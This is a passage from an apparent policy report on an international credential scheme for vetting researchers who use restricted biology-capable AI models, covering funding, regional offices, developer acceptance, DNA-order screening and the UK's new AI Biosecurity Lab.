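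Many countries would have no office able to vet researchers. Paraguay was not participating in ICAO's passport directory at the end of 2025, although joining it is much easier than running background checks. Such a country could authorise a neighbour or a regional body to vet its researchers. The Southern African Development Community already takes part in ICAO's directory alongside national governments. A regional office of five people would cost about €1 million a year. The countries it served would have to let it consult their records, and some would refuse.

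Training would help a country take over the work later, but it needs steady funding. ICAO finished coaching Cameroon, Barbados and Uganda on the quality of their passport data in 2025 and started no new partnerships while it redesigned the programme. ICAO also charges Malawi the same annual fee as the United States. A vetting directory should charge developers instead of countries, or base each country's fee on the number of credentials it issues.

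The scheme would achieve little if developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic declined the credential, or accepted it but repeated every check. Unless American law required them to honour the credential, the international body would have to make it worth accepting. The body could let developers refuse individual holders if they gave reasons, and it could publish how often each company refused. The companies would give up some control over their reputations, but they would have much less vetting to do.

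Companies that make DNA to order could also use the credential. The same Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have urged the US government to require DNA sellers to screen orders and keep records. In their open letter, the companies describe screening as including a check on who the customer is. If DNA sellers and AI developers accepted the same credential, researchers would have more reason to get it and developers more reason to recognise it. But it would also become more valuable to thieves, and mistakenly refusing it to a researcher could stop them from ordering DNA as well as from using a model.

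### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

National vetting offices would need people who understand both biology and AI, and Britain has just funded such people. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announces £100 million of government funding for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI, will collaborate on research.

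The lab has no announced role in vetting researchers. It will use restricted models itself, with access to OpenAI's through the company's biodefence programme. The Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's own description doesn't go that far, and this aim wouldn't necessarily involve checking researchers. The government could still add vetting to the lab's work, since Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of its remit have yet to emerge.

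The lab would be an awkward choice for vetting researchers. Up to two-thirds of its support comes from the two companies whose customers it would be vetting, mostly as credits for their own products. The lab will also be an independent non-profit, so it would need special permission to search police or security records. A government office that already clears foreign researchers would be better suited to those checks.

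The lab could still do a lot for a shared scheme by having its scientists advise the technical board on which models are dangerous, train reviewers from other countries, or sit on appeal panels in cases that don't involve OpenAI or Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" on AI, and lending experts to an international body would fit that ambition. Britain could also afford to pay for them. The £100 million pledged for the lab would cover more than 20 years of central vetting for 20,000 researchers a year, at the earlier estimate of €5 million a year.
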